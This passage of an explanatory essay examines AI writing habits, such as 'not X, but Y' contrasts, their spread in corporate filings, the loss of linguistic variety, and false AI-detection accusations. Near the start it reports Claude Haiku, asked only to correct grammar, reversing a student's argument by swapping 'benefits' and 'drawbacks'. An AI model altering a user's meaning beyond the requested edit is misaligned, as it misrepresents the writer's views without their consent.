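Even when told to revise for grammar, a model could change an argument. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new reason did not support.

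The prompts were less restrictive than they sound, however. The "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The grammar prompt came with the expert's feedback, which also covered claims, evidence and reasoning. Without the feedback, grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far:

| Model | Shift with feedback | Shift without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.042 | 0.013 |
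| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.033 | 0.012 |

Much of the change therefore probably came from models acting on the feedback. In one case, GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added several reasons why people distrust self-driving cars. The student added a similar passage in their own revision, so the expert had probably asked for it. The smaller shifts better indicate what happens when someone pastes in an essay and asks only for better grammar.

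### Figures that the models added

The examples that Abdulhai and colleagues published contain several rhetorical figures that the models introduced, although the researchers did not count such figures. One student, writing about a car crash that injured friends, said they would not buy a self-driving car. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the essay ends with the recommendation "Responsible progress, not blind embrace". Nobody in the essay had proposed a blind embrace, so this is an unlicensed correction of a straw man.

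In another essay, a student said that self-driving cars could save lives, energy and time. Claude Haiku 4.5 expanded the essay and added that the cars promise "not merely incremental improvements, but a fundamental reimagining" of transport.

Contrasts also appear in the essays on money. For one heavy user, the model wrote that happiness is "not merely a function of wealth but a tapestry" of values, relationships and experiences. When the user asked for a shorter version, the model dropped the contrast but kept the tapestry metaphor. A light user's finished essay uses "not … but rather" to replace the question of whether money leads to happiness with whether happiness requires financial stability. The model had suggested a similar contrast in its feedback, so people who write most of their own text may still pick up the figure from the model.

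These examples show the kinds of edits that models make, but not how common they are. Each of the 86 drafts has a revision by its author and several by each model, so researchers could count the corrective contrasts in the drafts and revisions. They could then use the decision tree from *Not X, but When* to judge how many the context called for.

The rhetorical figures are unlikely to have made the essays neutral. A writer who rejects X in favour of Y is taking a side. GPT-4o mini also comes from the same generation as GPT-4o, which used "rather than" no more often than human researchers did.

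### "It's not just X, it's Y" in corporate documents

The financial magazine Barron's searched companies' press releases, regulatory filings and transcripts of calls with analysts for the pattern "It's not just a …, it's a …". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it found the pattern in about 46 documents in 2022, 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025.

Liebergall (2026), in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*, quotes Citizens Financial Group's letter to shareholders: "Our ship is not just on the horizon—it is coming in." Citizens and the software company Synopsys, which also used the same figure, told Barron's that their communications teams use AI. The broker Schwab said that only people had written its example.

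The study counts documents containing the phrase, so part of the rise could come from growth in the number of documents searched. The phrase also remains rare, given that 500 large companies holding four earnings calls a year would alone produce 2,000 transcripts. The results may not apply to the blunter "it's not X, it's Y", because "not just X" implies that X is true.

### AI drafting or imitation

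The figure could spread because AI writes more of the text or because people pick up its style. Suppose AI writes a share s of all documents and uses a phrase r times as often as people do. If people's own habits stay the same, the phrase becomes more common by a factor of

1 + s × (r − 1)

Pangram's researchers estimate that AI uses "not just X but Y" three times as often as people do. The phrase would then only triple in frequency even if AI wrote every document, but the Barron's count rose 4.2-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the ratio were 12, as Druck found for GPT-6 Astra's corrective phrases as a group, AI would need to write only 29% of the documents to produce that rise. The rise could therefore come from AI drafting alone or from a mixture of AI drafting and people imitating AI.

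Speech is better evidence of imitation than writing, because people in conversation can't paste in a chatbot's answer. Mezeklieva cites research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became roughly 25% to 50% more common each year in unscripted conversations and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may have prepared their talks with AI, but that is less likely for the conversations.

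Nobody seems to have done the same for corrective contrasts, although earnings calls would suit the purpose. Executives usually read out prepared remarks and then answer analysts' questions. If these contrasts became more common in the answers too, executives would probably have picked them up themselves.

### Loss of variety

Writers can also start to sound alike without sharing any particular rhetorical figure. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) measured how much texts differ in complexity using variance, which is zero if every text is equally complex and grows as the texts differ more.

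Researchers took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish them. With two of their prompts, one to rephrase and one to fix syntax and grammar, variance fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the stories, which halved their variance. The exception came when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, which made them more varied.

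Polishing also made software less accurate at guessing an author's age, politics or personality from their writing, though the software still did better than chance. When it guessed wrong, it tended to mistake Republicans for Democrats and younger writers for older ones.

Sourati and colleagues found a similar loss of variety outside the laboratory, in about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts. Variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, it was already falling before the release and fell nearly three times as fast afterwards.

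AI use may not explain all of the fall in variance. A rise in AI-written text predicted a later fall for the abstracts and the stories, but not for the news articles. The result for the stories is fragile because it relies on 20 months of lags in only 83 months of data. Sourati and colleagues suggest that journalists may be imitating AI text they have read, but did not test this.

They also conclude that polishing preserves a text's core meaning, which seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. In 87% of cases, the similarity between the original and the polished version was above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. But their prompts asked only for changes of wording and included no expert feedback on the argument. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that grammar edits shifted the meaning much less without such feedback. A high score for a whole text can also hide an important change, such as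 swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in one sentence, which reverses the argument but barely alters the essay's vocabulary.

### Writers who avoid AI's habits

Other writers instead avoid anything that readers associate with AI. Mezeklieva describes people on social media who say they have given up "delve" or the em dash. "Delve" also became less common in research papers after researchers and online communities identified it as a sign of AI, while "significant", which ChatGPT also uses often but which attracted less attention, kept rising. Avoidance is a plausible explanation, but newer models also use some of the notorious words less, which would have a similar effect.

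In her master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva asked participants to edit a news article so that it read more like human writing than the output of a simulated AI model. Each edited version went to the next participant, and the simulated model adopted the earlier participants' strategies, so each person had to find new ones.

Participants kept finding edits they thought made the text more human, to the end of every chain. However, the vocabulary became steadily less varied as the text passed from person to person. Sentence structure showed no comparable change, and errors increased only slightly, in the early rounds. Avoiding AI's style could therefore also make writing plainer and more uniform, at least when writers don't coordinate their choices. The participants judged their own success, so the experiment doesn't show whether other readers would have found the edited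 texts more human.

### False accusations

Writers have a practical reason to avoid these habits. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports for NPR that editors are screening submissions with imperfect detection software. Writers who say the software wrongly flagged their work don't know why it did, and some fear for their reputations or jobs.

Even an accurate detector can lead to a high share of false accusations if AI wrote few of the submissions. In published tests, Binoculars, the tool that Sourati and colleagues used, caught more than 95% of AI texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human ones. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 submissions, of which AI wrote 20. At rates of exactly 95% and 1%, the tool would flag 19 of the AI submissions and about 10 of the 980 written by people, so about a third of the accusations would be false.

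A single phrase is much weaker evidence. Suppose AI wrote one submission in ten, and AI submissions are three times as likely as human ones to contain "not just X but Y". Finding the phrase raises the probability that AI wrote a submission from 10% to 25%. If an editor rejected every submission with the phrase, three out of four rejected submissions would be human-written. Readers still react to such cues, as the false alarms about 2019 papers in the "rather than" study showed.

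### When corrections look suspicious

Salvaggio fears that writers will give up useful constructions, which would matter most in corrections of fact. Suppose a pharmacy has printed the wrong instructions and writes to its customers, "Take this tablet before meals, not after." A writer worried about sounding like a chatbot might delete "not after". Customers who remember the old instructions could then miss the change, as experiments by Weil and colleagues suggest.

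Other wordings can identify a reader's mistake without resembling the chatbot figure, such as "Our last leaflet was wrong. Take this tablet before meals." This is longer, though, and the writer has to know where the mistake came from. A teacher correcting a common misunderstanding often doesn't know that, and may need to say plainly what isn't true.

No one knows how many writers have stopped making such corrections. The figure was still becoming more common in corporate documents in 2025 and on web pages in early 2026, but both include AI-written text, which could hide a decline in what people write themselves.
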